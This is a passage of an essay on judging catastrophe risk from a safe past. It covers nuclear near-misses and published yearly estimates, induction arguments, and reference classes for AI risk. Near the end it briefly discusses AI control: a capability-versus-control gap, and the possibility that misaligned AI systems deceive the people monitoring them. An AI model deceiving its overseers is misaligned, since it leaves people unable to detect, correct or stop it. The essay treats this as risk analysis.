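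History B is three to four times as worrying as history A, although both contain the same number of close calls. If we know nothing about incidents, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 1.4% a year after 72 quiet years. History B leaves that figure almost unchanged and history A cuts it by three quarters, so neither is more worrying than the bare record. Close calls should therefore alarm mainly people who began with a much lower estimate, for instance because they thought deterrence almost infallible. Learning that most incidents stopped early should reassure someone who already took a risk of 1% a year seriously.

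The real record is a mixture. The 1979 tape led to an emergency conference before a check caught the error. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed, according to Baum and colleagues. That looks like history B, though an accidental explosion on American soil would not necessarily have started a war.

The example also treats the three barriers as independent, but a crisis probably weakens them all at once. Operators are more likely to believe an alarm, commanders are more likely to pass it on, and leaders have less time and more reason to fear the worst. A safeguard's success in a calm month of 1979 may therefore be weak evidence that it would have held in October 1962.

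Baum and colleagues also suggest that the years without nuclear war are unreliable evidence of low risk, because a large enough war would have left few people to look back on it. This is the anthropic shadow argument again, and it fails here for the reasons given earlier.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

Baum and colleagues decline to estimate the probability of nuclear war because they would have to judge how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about this. Others have made that judgement and estimated the probability.

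The most detailed estimate covers only "inadvertent" war, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of failures would cause a disaster. In the American system, a warning from one type of sensor leads to a first conference, which happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If another type of sensor confirms the warning, officers hold a more serious conference, which happened six times in those seven years. At the next stage, the president would have to decide whether to launch.

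Barrett and colleagues had real counts for the early stages. For the last two steps, which they assumed had never happened, they used the same reasoning as Laplace's rule. They ran the model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. The median was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, but the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. When they assumed that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

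The cancelling described in the previous section also appears in their model. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell by less than the number of alarms did. Fewer harmless alarms meant less evidence that serious alarms stop before they reach the president, so the model assigned each serious alarm a higher risk.

Hellman's first estimate, from 2008, followed a single path from a provocation to a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis and then to full-scale nuclear war. He multiplied 0.06 provocations a year by a one-in-three chance of such a crisis, a 10% to 50% chance that someone would then use a nuclear weapon, and a 10% to 50% chance of escalation to full-scale war. This gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of full-scale nuclear war by that path.

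He now prefers a rougher argument that covers every path to nuclear war. The risk is probably below 10% a year, since the world has survived 66 years of mutual deterrence. He thinks it is probably above 0.1% a year, because at that rate current policies could continue for about a thousand years before disaster became likely. That period would include roughly 15 crises like the Cuban one, and he doubts that the world could get through them all. He therefore estimates the risk at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three.

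The lower limit depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If each such crisis has a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, which was Kennedy's lower figure, the chance of avoiding war in all 15 is about 1 in 440. If Bundy's figure is right, that chance is 86%, and Hellman's argument against an annual risk of 0.1% fails.

Lundgren's estimate is the highest. He took a figure midway between Kennedy's and Bundy's, added the risks from mishaps and conventional war, and adjusted his estimates for the fact that no nuclear war had occurred. He put the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War at 61%, or about 2.1% a year over 44 years. Making all ten of his main assumptions more optimistic, each by a factor of two, lowered this to 16%, while making them all more pessimistic raised it to 95%.

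Without the Petrov alarm, Lundgren's estimate of the risk from mishaps during the Cold War falls from 35% to 15%. He counts the alarm as the only mishap that anyone mistook for an enemy attack, because he reasons that the Soviet command had set up an error-prone system that should have passed it on as real. But Petrov did not mistake it for an attack. Someone who sees him as part of the system would count the incident as a success and get the lower estimate.

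Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) combines historical frequencies, expert surveys and predictions from forecasters with good track records. It estimates a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance per year of one between the United States and Russia. Rodriguez warns that both figures look more precise than they are.

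More recent forecasts are lower, partly because they are about larger wars. In a survey published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was about 5% among the experts and 1% among the forecasters.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly risk | Chance within 50 years at that rate |
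|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent US–Russia war | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) | 36% (1% to 97%) |
| Hellman, 2008 | All-out war from a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 1% to 22% |
| Hellman, later | Major nuclear war by any path | About 1% | 39% |
| Lundgren | Any nuclear war, at Cold War rates | 2.1% | 65% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 42% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.2% | 11% |
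| Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.05% | 2% |

Several of the older estimates cluster around 1%, but their agreement is weak evidence because they draw on the same quiet decades and the same few incidents. A record of 72 quiet years would give a figure near 1% even without a model. Scouras notes that people asked for subjective probabilities of nuclear disaster tend to answer either 1% or 50%, which suggests that their intuition is very coarse. When a 2005 survey asked 79 experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

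The extinction researcher Simon Beard reviewed some of these studies and put the risk at around 0.1% a year, though he said it could be considerably higher. He thinks near misses are a regular feature of having nuclear weapons rather than freak accidents, but that calm judgement tends to prevail. That seems a fair reading of the incidents, but the yearly risk could still plausibly be anywhere from a few hundredths of a per cent to a few per cent.

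### How people learn from close calls

A close call may also change later risk because people react to it, but psychological research on those reactions is mostly discouraging. In 2008 the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, but in one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck prevented failure. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

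In a related experiment, participants operating an imaginary Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through a likely sandstorm. They knew a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made the risk feel smaller, without necessarily changing what people thought the probability was.

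The participants knew the risk, unlike a forecaster whose only evidence is a run of quiet years. Their earlier escapes were therefore no evidence that the next drive would be safer.

In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how people hear about the escape. People who hear only that a hurricane left a house unharmed become less inclined to protect themselves from the next one, while those who learn how nearly it did serious damage become more careful. The two sides of the nuclear debate describe close calls in these same two ways, so their accounts could affect how much risk leaders will accept, whichever side is right about the past.

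The rover experiment tested students in a simulation, not officers in a missile bunker, but the nuclear record shows signs of similar complacency. After the training tape incident in 1979, a US State Department official wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". In other cases, governments became more cautious. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline the year after the Cuban crisis, and the US Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air after one crashed in Greenland in 1968. Because of changes like these, even an agreed estimate of the risk in 1962 would be a poor estimate of the risk today.

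### From nuclear war to global collapse

None of the yearly figures is an estimate of global collapse. "Any nuclear war" includes a single warhead fired at a remote airfield. The Second World War also counts, and Japan recovered within a generation, though only one country then had the bomb and it had very few. At the other extreme, Scouras thinks a large war could kill billions and set civilisation back by centuries. He rules out extinction because he sees no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth.

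There are fewer estimates of how often a nuclear war would lead to collapse than of how likely such a war is, and most measure deaths rather than collapse. The informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, cited earlier on pandemics, also asked about nuclear war. Rethink Priorities converts the answers into yearly risks of 0.39% for a war that kills at least a million people, 0.12% for one that kills at least a billion, and 0.011% for one that causes extinction. By these figures, about one in three wars that kill at least a million people would kill at least a billion, and about one in 35 would cause extinction. But the figures are medians from separate questions, so these ratios may not match any single respondent's beliefs.

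In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecaster with a strong track record gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8%. Their estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by then were about 0.07% and 0.55%. Both groups evidently thought that some people would very probably survive even such a catastrophe.

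Much of the uncertainty comes from nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and famine after one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. Those estimates assume that a great deal of smoke gets high into the atmosphere and that people have little success in adapting. Researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory modelled the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that far less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate for years.

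Even if we knew how many people a nuclear war would kill, we would not know whether governments and trade would survive. Suppose that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year and a one-in-three chance of causing global collapse if it does. The chance of collapse from nuclear war within 50 years is then about 15%. With a yearly risk of 0.2% and a one-in-twenty chance of collapse, it is 0.5%. Neither pair of numbers is unreasonable on the present evidence, and the results differ by a factor of 30.

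## When does a safe past stop being a guide?

Most estimates of nuclear risk apply Cold War rates to the present, although the weapons, the warning systems and the people in charge have all changed. People who expect the coming decades to be as safe as the last eight extend this constant-risk assumption to every danger. Years without a catastrophe can't confirm the assumption alone, so we also need to know why the past was safe and whether that reason still applies.

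### Russell's chicken

The philosopher Bertrand Russell observes in "On Induction", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), that domestic animals expect food whenever they see the person who usually feeds them, but that the man who has fed a chicken all its life eventually wrings its neck.

Farmers typically slaughter chickens raised for meat at about six weeks. Suppose the chicken estimated its risk with Laplace's rule. After one day of meals, the rule gives a one-in-three chance that it will be killed the next day. After 41 days, the rule gives 1 in 43. The estimate falls every day, as in the Lindy effect, so it is lowest on the evening before the slaughter.

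The chicken calculates correctly from the data it has. Russell points out that a probability is always relative to the available data, and that further data can change it greatly. A man who has seen many white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but he should be less confident if he knows how much colour varies in other species. The chicken knows nothing about the poultry trade, and learning what happened to last year's chickens would improve its prediction far more than another week of meals.

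Russell did not conclude that people should stop learning from the past. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, but also because spinning bodies like the earth keep spinning unless something interferes. That explanation also depends on past experience, but on far more of it, since the same laws of motion cover countless other objects. We can also use it to identify what could prevent a sunrise, such as a collision with another large body, which we couldn't learn by counting past sunrises.

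We would need a similar explanation of why civilisation has never collapsed worldwide. For most of history, the main reason was probably that nobody had the means to cause a global collapse and regions were too loosely connected to collapse together. Deterrence, treaties and good judgement have had to prevent global collapse only since people acquired such means, so earlier centuries are poor evidence of how well those safeguards work.

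### Why novelty is not enough

Something new appears every year, so novelty alone is a bad reason to disregard a good record. The chicken has no reason to worry about the farmer's new hat, but if it understood farms, it would worry when he started weighing the birds, because farmers sell birds once they reach a certain weight. Likewise, someone who thinks a new technology threatens civilisation should be able to explain how it could cause a collapse and support parts of that explanation with evidence available beforehand. Concorde's burst tyres could have provided such evidence before the crash.

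A simple calculation shows how much depends on that evidence. Suppose the yearly risk of global collapse used to be 0.01%, and you think there is an 80% chance that it still is and a 20% chance that some new mechanism has raised it to 1%. The chance of collapse within 50 years is then about 8%, compared with 0.5% if nothing has changed, and nearly all of the 8% comes from the less likely case. If you give the new mechanism only a 1% chance, the total is 0.9%. You can't choose between 20% and 1% by looking at a thousand safe years from before the mechanism existed.

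Only the years since a danger appeared are evidence of how likely it is to cause disaster, and there may be few of them. If a danger has existed for 20 years without causing a disaster, the exact version of the rule of three allows a yearly risk of up to 14%, and the time-invariant rule gives a 71% chance of disaster within the next 50 years. These figures are high mainly because the record is so short, so they are no reason to panic.

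### The case that the danger has grown

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) agrees with optimists about much of the past. He quotes Macaulay with approval, notes that progress has continued for another 190 years, and accepts that pessimists must explain why it should fail now. His own explanation starts with the first atomic bomb in 1945. He argues that humanity then became powerful enough that it might destroy itself, and that the threat from within came to exceed the threat from nature. Within a decade, a single hydrogen bomb held more energy than all the explosives used in the Second World War.

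Ord also describes how the harm could become global. Earlier weapons harmed only the places they hit, but a nuclear winter would affect countries that took no part in the war.

This argument applies better to collapse than to extinction. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord writes that there is no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would kill everyone, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. He is writing about existential risk, which includes extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential, but not a dark age from which people recover. Global collapse, as defined here, includes such a dark age, so his estimates could be too low for collapse even if they are too high for extinction.

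In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general reason to expect the risk to change. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" and doesn't credit careful policy for the lack of black balls.

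Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. Even if only a tiny share of people wanted to destroy a city, there could have been hundreds of them. When Szilard had his idea, he could not have known that bombs would be difficult to make.

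Bostrom also compares two calculations by nuclear scientists. Before the first atomic test, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that they made their mistake in the second calculation rather than the first.

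The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. By "devastation" he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. But medieval Europe lost a larger share of its people without collapsing, so an event could meet this definition without causing global collapse.

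Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His remark about luck is harder to defend, because we would also see a long run of white and grey balls if the urn contained no black ones. The nuclear examples show that nobody could rule out a black ball in advance, but they don't show that any exist. Earlier draws can also make later ones safer, as when vaccines exist before someone engineers a virus. Bostrom allows for this, since in his account vulnerabilities can close as well as open.

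Engineered pathogens are the example that most worries people who share Ord's view. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier passed H5N1 bird flu through ferrets until it could spread between mammals, so researchers can already give a virus a dangerous trait it lacked. Ord adds that germs have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise. As the techniques get easier, more people can use them, and it becomes more likely that one of those people will want to cause mass death. He expects AI language models to speed this up. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the evidence for such warnings is limited, since no such attack has happened, and that informed people still disagree about how much to worry.

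Closer connections between countries can turn a local failure into a global one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals on several continents in one day. Most services recovered within days, so the incident is evidence of resilience as well as shared weakness. An attack that also destroyed equipment would be harder to recover from.

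Advanced AI is the newest candidate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, begin with the observation that technologies fail all the time, so the existence of failures doesn't make AI exceptional. They locate the danger in a combination of properties. An AI system could work across many fields, use tools, carry out long sequences of actions and run in a great many places at once. If essential institutions all relied on the same few models, they could also fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to monitor, restrain and stop them:

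G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap, but the formula helps to show that control would have to keep pace with capability for risk to stay constant. A widening gap need not lead to catastrophe, because existing safeguards may have some margin.

In 2024 Ord was somewhat reassured that the leading AI systems were language models, which had absorbed a great deal of human writing about values and were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals by acting in the world). But he expected that people could build agents out of them, and developers have since done so. He also warned that the largest companies on earth had begun to race each other, which gives them a reason to cut corners on safety.

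### The case for continuity

Humanity's ability to prevent and survive disasters has also grown. According to Ord, the share of people living on less than two dollars a day, adjusted for prices, has fallen from 19 in 20 before the Industrial Revolution to one in ten today. Literacy has risen from one in ten people to more than eight in ten, and life expectancy from between 20 and 30 years to 72. A richer and better educated world can spend more on research, hospitals and repairs.

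Some of these defences work against specific dangers. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. World cereal stocks amount to about 30% of a year's consumption. Ord describes sequencing methods that read all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown germ before anyone has symptoms. Better ventilation and air filters could slow almost any airborne disease, natural or engineered, without people having to change their behaviour much.

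The outlook can also improve when people understand a danger better, as has happened with climate change. Ord reports that the world is no longer on the worst of the standard emissions paths, partly because of efforts to cut emissions. Climate scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Cutting emissions reduced the danger itself, while the narrower range only showed that extreme warming had been less likely than people feared, much as 81 quiet years are evidence about which of two kinds of world we live in.

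Optimists have to meet the same standard as pessimists, by showing that a defence works at the scale of the danger. Three or four months of grain can cover one bad harvest but would not replace several years of lost harvests after a nuclear war, and asteroid surveys don't protect anyone from a virus. Greater wealth is a good reason to think that the world can withstand larger shocks than before, but it doesn't show that defences have kept pace with the dangers.

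The other argument for continuity is that the high estimates of risk lack support. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, by James Fodor, examines Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, most of it from AI and engineered pandemics. Fodor argues that people so often exaggerate risks to humanity that such figures call for scepticism, and notes that Ord himself advises against exaggeration.

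Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed criticism of this estimate. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he finds that the relevant chapter gives well-known facts about laboratory leaks and weapons programmes, but no argument that leads from them to 1 in 30. The US government commissioned a thousand-page report on research that makes germs more dangerous, and the largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, about 1% of humanity. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes judged that it never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a single battle.

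One reader replied that Ord's figure covers the whole period to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than it is now. There can't yet be direct evidence of that. It is a good reason to treat past failures as weak evidence of future safety, since the Soviet programme ended before modern gene editing existed. But it isn't a reason to prefer an estimate of 1 in 30 to one of, say, 1 in 3,000. Thorstad has shown that Ord's number is poorly supported, but not that the risk is tiny.

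A statistical bias may also inflate high estimates. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) discusses the "optimizer's curse", which arises when people make rough estimates of many things and then concentrate on the highest. Suppose ten dangers each have a true risk of 1%, and each estimate is wrong by a random factor of up to ten in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be about 7%. The danger ranked highest is probably there partly because its risk was overestimated, and the vaguest estimates can be the furthest off. But the right correction depends on the size of the errors, which is hard to know when nobody can check the estimates against outcomes.

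People who think the risk is high now usually expect it to change in the future too. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. Anyone who thinks the risk is this high but expects a long future must therefore believe that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that without such a fall, pessimism tends to weaken the case for spending heavily on existential risk, because a disaster averted now would probably only be followed by another. His argument concerns the value of reducing the risk and leaves open how high the risk is.

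### Thirty technologies without a global catastrophe

People who expect civilisation to continue answer warnings about unprecedented dangers by pointing out that steam engines, electricity, aircraft and antibiotics were also unprecedented, and none of them ended civilisation. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on novelty alone, and we can estimate how reassuring it is.

Suppose there have been 30 major technologies and none has caused a global catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%, on the chance that a given technology causes one. As with the quiet years, the record is little help in choosing between lower figures. The chance of seeing no catastrophe from 30 technologies would be 40% if each had a 3% chance of causing one, and 74% if each had a 1% chance. Laplace's rule gives about a 3% chance of catastrophe from the next technology, or 9% from the next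 three together.

The number 30 is arbitrary, but a longer list would not help much. If we counted 300 inventions, the bound on the risk from each would fall to 1%, but we would also count ten times as many per decade. The two changes cancel out, as they did when we doubled the number of nuclear close calls.

A bigger weakness is that the calculation treats the next technology as a random draw from the same group. Nobody thinks the bicycle could have destroyed civilisation, so its safety record is not evidence about technologies that might. Perhaps four items on the list could plausibly have caused worldwide devastation: nuclear weapons, engineered microbes, fossil fuels and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. With four cases, the 95% bound is 53% and Laplace's rule gives 17%. Three of those records are also unfinished. Governments agreed to phase out the ozone-damaging chemicals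 in 1987, but the world still has nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and laboratories that modify viruses.

The reply is also false if it covers regional collapse. Bostrom points out that European ships and weapons were in effect a black ball for many peoples of the Americas and Australia. He knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, though he mentions the theory that Easter Islanders caused their own collapse by cutting down their forests. In 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues undermined that example when they reported that ancient genomes from the island show no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived.

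### Technology, weapon or species?

Any base rate for AI depends greatly on which past cases we compare it with. This is called the reference class problem. The table applies Laplace's rule to four reference classes.

| AI as | Past cases | What happened | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology | 30 major technologies | No global collapse | 3% (global collapse) |
| A weapon of mass destruction | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | No global collapse | 20% (global collapse) |
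| A more capable species | Four other kinds of human alive when ours left Africa | All died out | 83% (extinction) |
| A more capable species | About 6,000 species of mammal since 1500 | About 80 died out | 1% (extinction) |

AI fits each class in some respects. Companies design and sell it as they do other technologies, and owners normally switch off machines that misbehave. Armies can also use it as a weapon. They have used all three types of weapon in the table, so that class is much stronger evidence of harm in war than of collapse. The comparison with species applies if AI systems come to plan and compete for resources better than people do. Bostrom thinks our ancestors' superior technology probably helped to drive the Neanderthals to extinction. But the Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*, train it or control its food supply. The class "a more capable species" can also give either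 83% or 1%, depending on whether we compare ourselves to the Neanderthals or to mammals in general.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no set of past events is similar enough to extinction caused by AI to support a usable estimate of its probability. Political forecasters have a weaker basis for their estimates than car insurers, since they have to decide which past events count as similar, but they at least have some to choose from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that theory can make up for the lack of similar events, as it does for asteroids, where physics connects an object's size and speed to the damage it would do. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

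They are right that neither 3% nor 83% is a measurement. But their argument rules out confident low estimates as well as high ones, so it doesn't support dismissing the danger as too improbable to think about. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which works well for cheap precautions such as better monitoring. A costly measure, such as halting AI development for years, is worthwhile only if the risk is large enough, so anyone who decides for or against it is making at least a rough judgement of the probability.

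To judge whether a safe past is still a guide, we can look at why past cases turned out as they did. Russell's chicken couldn't do this, because it didn't know why it was being fed. People have mostly kept control of their technologies, while the Neanderthals faced rivals they could not control. Whether AI is more like those technologies or those rivals depends on whether people can keep control of it, and more examples of either kind won't settle that.

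### What a case for safety from AI has to contain

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out four ways humanity could survive the development of AI, and they see a serious difficulty with each.

| How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientists can't work out how to make AI extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, with a great deal of money and talent behind it |
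| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, and each gains by continuing |
| Alignment: powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | AIs and people may compete for resources and control |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up |

Franzen's reasons for optimism fit this scheme. His belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI would value humanity is an alignment story, and his hope that people would have equally powerful AIs on their side is closest to an oversight story.

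Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, so disaster requires all of them to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. To keep the chance of disaster at or below 5%, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus works must also believe that, if both failed, alignment or oversight would have at least a 75% chance of working.

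But the layers can't be assessed separately. If alignment has failed, AIs may deceive the people monitoring them, which would make oversight less likely to work. If this lowers oversight's chance of working from 50% to 20%, the chance that every layer fails rises from 6.25% to 10%.

But the calculation assumes that disaster is certain once all four layers have failed. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this assumption has to be justified separately. An account of extinction has to explain how the harm would spread, why nobody could stop it, and why scattered groups of people could not adapt and survive. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the rest. If disaster followed only half the time, the 6.25% would fall to about 3%.

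Cappelen and colleagues consider several thousand years, and their idea of disaster includes near-extinction and a world in which people live on but can no longer make meaningful choices. These are therefore not estimates of near-term extinction or collapse. Some of the stories are easier to believe over a few decades, because small risks have less time to add up and a 50-year ban would be enough, though it would be almost useless over thousands of years.

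The historical evidence on bans of that length is mixed. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no known deaths, yet American utilities ordered hardly any new reactors for about three decades afterwards. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. An early accident with AI might lead to a ban, or governments might tolerate it as they tolerate road deaths.

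## Do past false alarms discredit new warnings?

Whether governments restrict a technology before an accident depends partly on whether they believe the people who predict one. Critics point out that earlier forecasters wrongly predicted mass starvation, worldwide computer failure or the end of the world. Like Mueller's list of failed prophecies, these errors are evidence about how far to trust forecasters, whereas the argument from past survival relies on evidence about how dangerous the world is.

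Suppose a man in a river valley announces every spring that the town will flood, and 50 years pass without a flood. His warnings then deserve little attention, but the town may still need a flood wall. If the chance of a flood is 1% each year, there is a 61% chance of going 50 years in a row without one.

### Why there are so many prophets

Steven Pinker makes a strong case for distrusting such warnings in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He notes that people have announced an imminent doomsday at least since the Hebrew prophets, and that Hollywood has made more than 250 films about the end of the world. He argues that people think a disaster is likelier if they can easily picture it, and that they give bad news too much weight. Commentators who predict something dreadful also look serious, while calmer ones look naive. If that is why people issue warnings, they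 would issue them even if there were no danger, so a new warning would be very weak evidence of danger.

Pinker also thinks that false alarms can do great harm. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles, and notes that the American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by saying that Iraq might be developing nuclear weapons. Constant talk of doom may also make people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

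Pinker accepts that some warnings are true, and he calls climate change and nuclear war real threats that are "nowhere near being solved". He compares the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K computer bug, but he also gives separate reasons for dismissing the fear of AI. He argues that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would hardly be foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. The record of earlier predictions of doom has no bearing on whether those claims are right.

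Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, relies on the record much more directly. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI, and he reduces their worry to the claim that a being with godlike powers may arrive soon, and that it will bring heaven on earth if we prepare and death if we don't. The many past claims of this form have all been wrong so far, so he gives new ones almost no weight. Surveys of experts who already believe the claim would not change his mind much.

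The argument that past false alarms discredit new warnings depends on grouping warnings about AI with religious prophecies. Someone in the Aztec capital in 1519 would have been wrong to dismiss reports of powerful strangers because earlier prophecies had failed. The city fell two years later. Many of the failed prophecies also come from a few related religious traditions, so their failures are not all independent evidence against new warnings.

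Briggs later restated his main claim more modestly in a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. He still held that warnings about AI resemble prophecies of a messiah, and called this at least an exceptional coincidence. But he also thought people had underrated another explanation: the danger is real but so unfamiliar that people describe it through stories they already know. If so, the resemblance is evidence of how people talk about AI, not of whether it is dangerous.

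*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* answers him with the anthropic shadow. Nobody would survive to see a prediction of the end of the world come true, so for all we know the prophets may be very reliable. This argument fails because, as noted earlier, survival is itself evidence. If 20 prophets each had an independent, even chance of being right, the chance of all 20 being wrong would be about one in a million. Besides, most failed warnings were about famines, wars or breakdowns that would have left plenty of people to confirm them.

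### What Andreessen and LeCun actually argued

Two well-known technologists, often cited in this debate as dismissing fears of AI because earlier fears were mistaken, are more careful than that in their own words.

In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay that condemned "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI and likened it to a moral panic (Guzman 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*). He traced the fear that our inventions will destroy us to the myth of Prometheus. But he granted that many new technologies have had bad results, so a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. His main reason for thinking that AI won't decide to kill everyone was that it is not alive and doesn't want anything.

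In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann LeCun*), the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, recalled fears that electricity would kill everyone and that train passengers would be unable to breathe above 50 kilometres an hour. He recommended the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper cuttings about such fears, including some that blamed jazz or comic books for young people not wanting to work. He used these examples to explain why people fear change, and ended by asking which dangers are real and which are imaginary.

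LeCun's main argument is about engineering. Before a public debate on AI in Toronto, he told The Hub (2023) that making AI safe would be like making jet engines safe: difficult and slow, but people would do it because nobody wants a dangerous product. He expected capable AI to arrive gradually, with time to correct mistakes, and developers to build it without any drive to dominate. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who spoke on his side, seems to have relied more on past fears. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* recalls that she treated earlier exaggerated fears as a reason to think the danger unlikely, and doubts that LeCun used them that way.

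### Choosing the examples

The simplest version of the argument is common online. One social media thread described old fears about coffee and invited readers to conclude that AI will turn out to be harmless too. This is now known as the "coffeepocalypse" argument.

A single example shows only that people have at some time feared something harmless, which nobody doubted. Anyone who goes looking for a mistaken fear will find one, so finding one is almost no evidence about AI. An opponent could reply with tobacco and leaded petrol, which did enormous harm while people worried too little about them, and that would prove just as little. (Coffee isn't even a clear case of a mistaken fear. Kings worried that coffee houses would encourage rebellion, and political opponents did organise in them.)

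People who worry about AI make the same mistake when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. The story is a good reason not to be certain that something is impossible, but it doesn't make any particular invention more likely.

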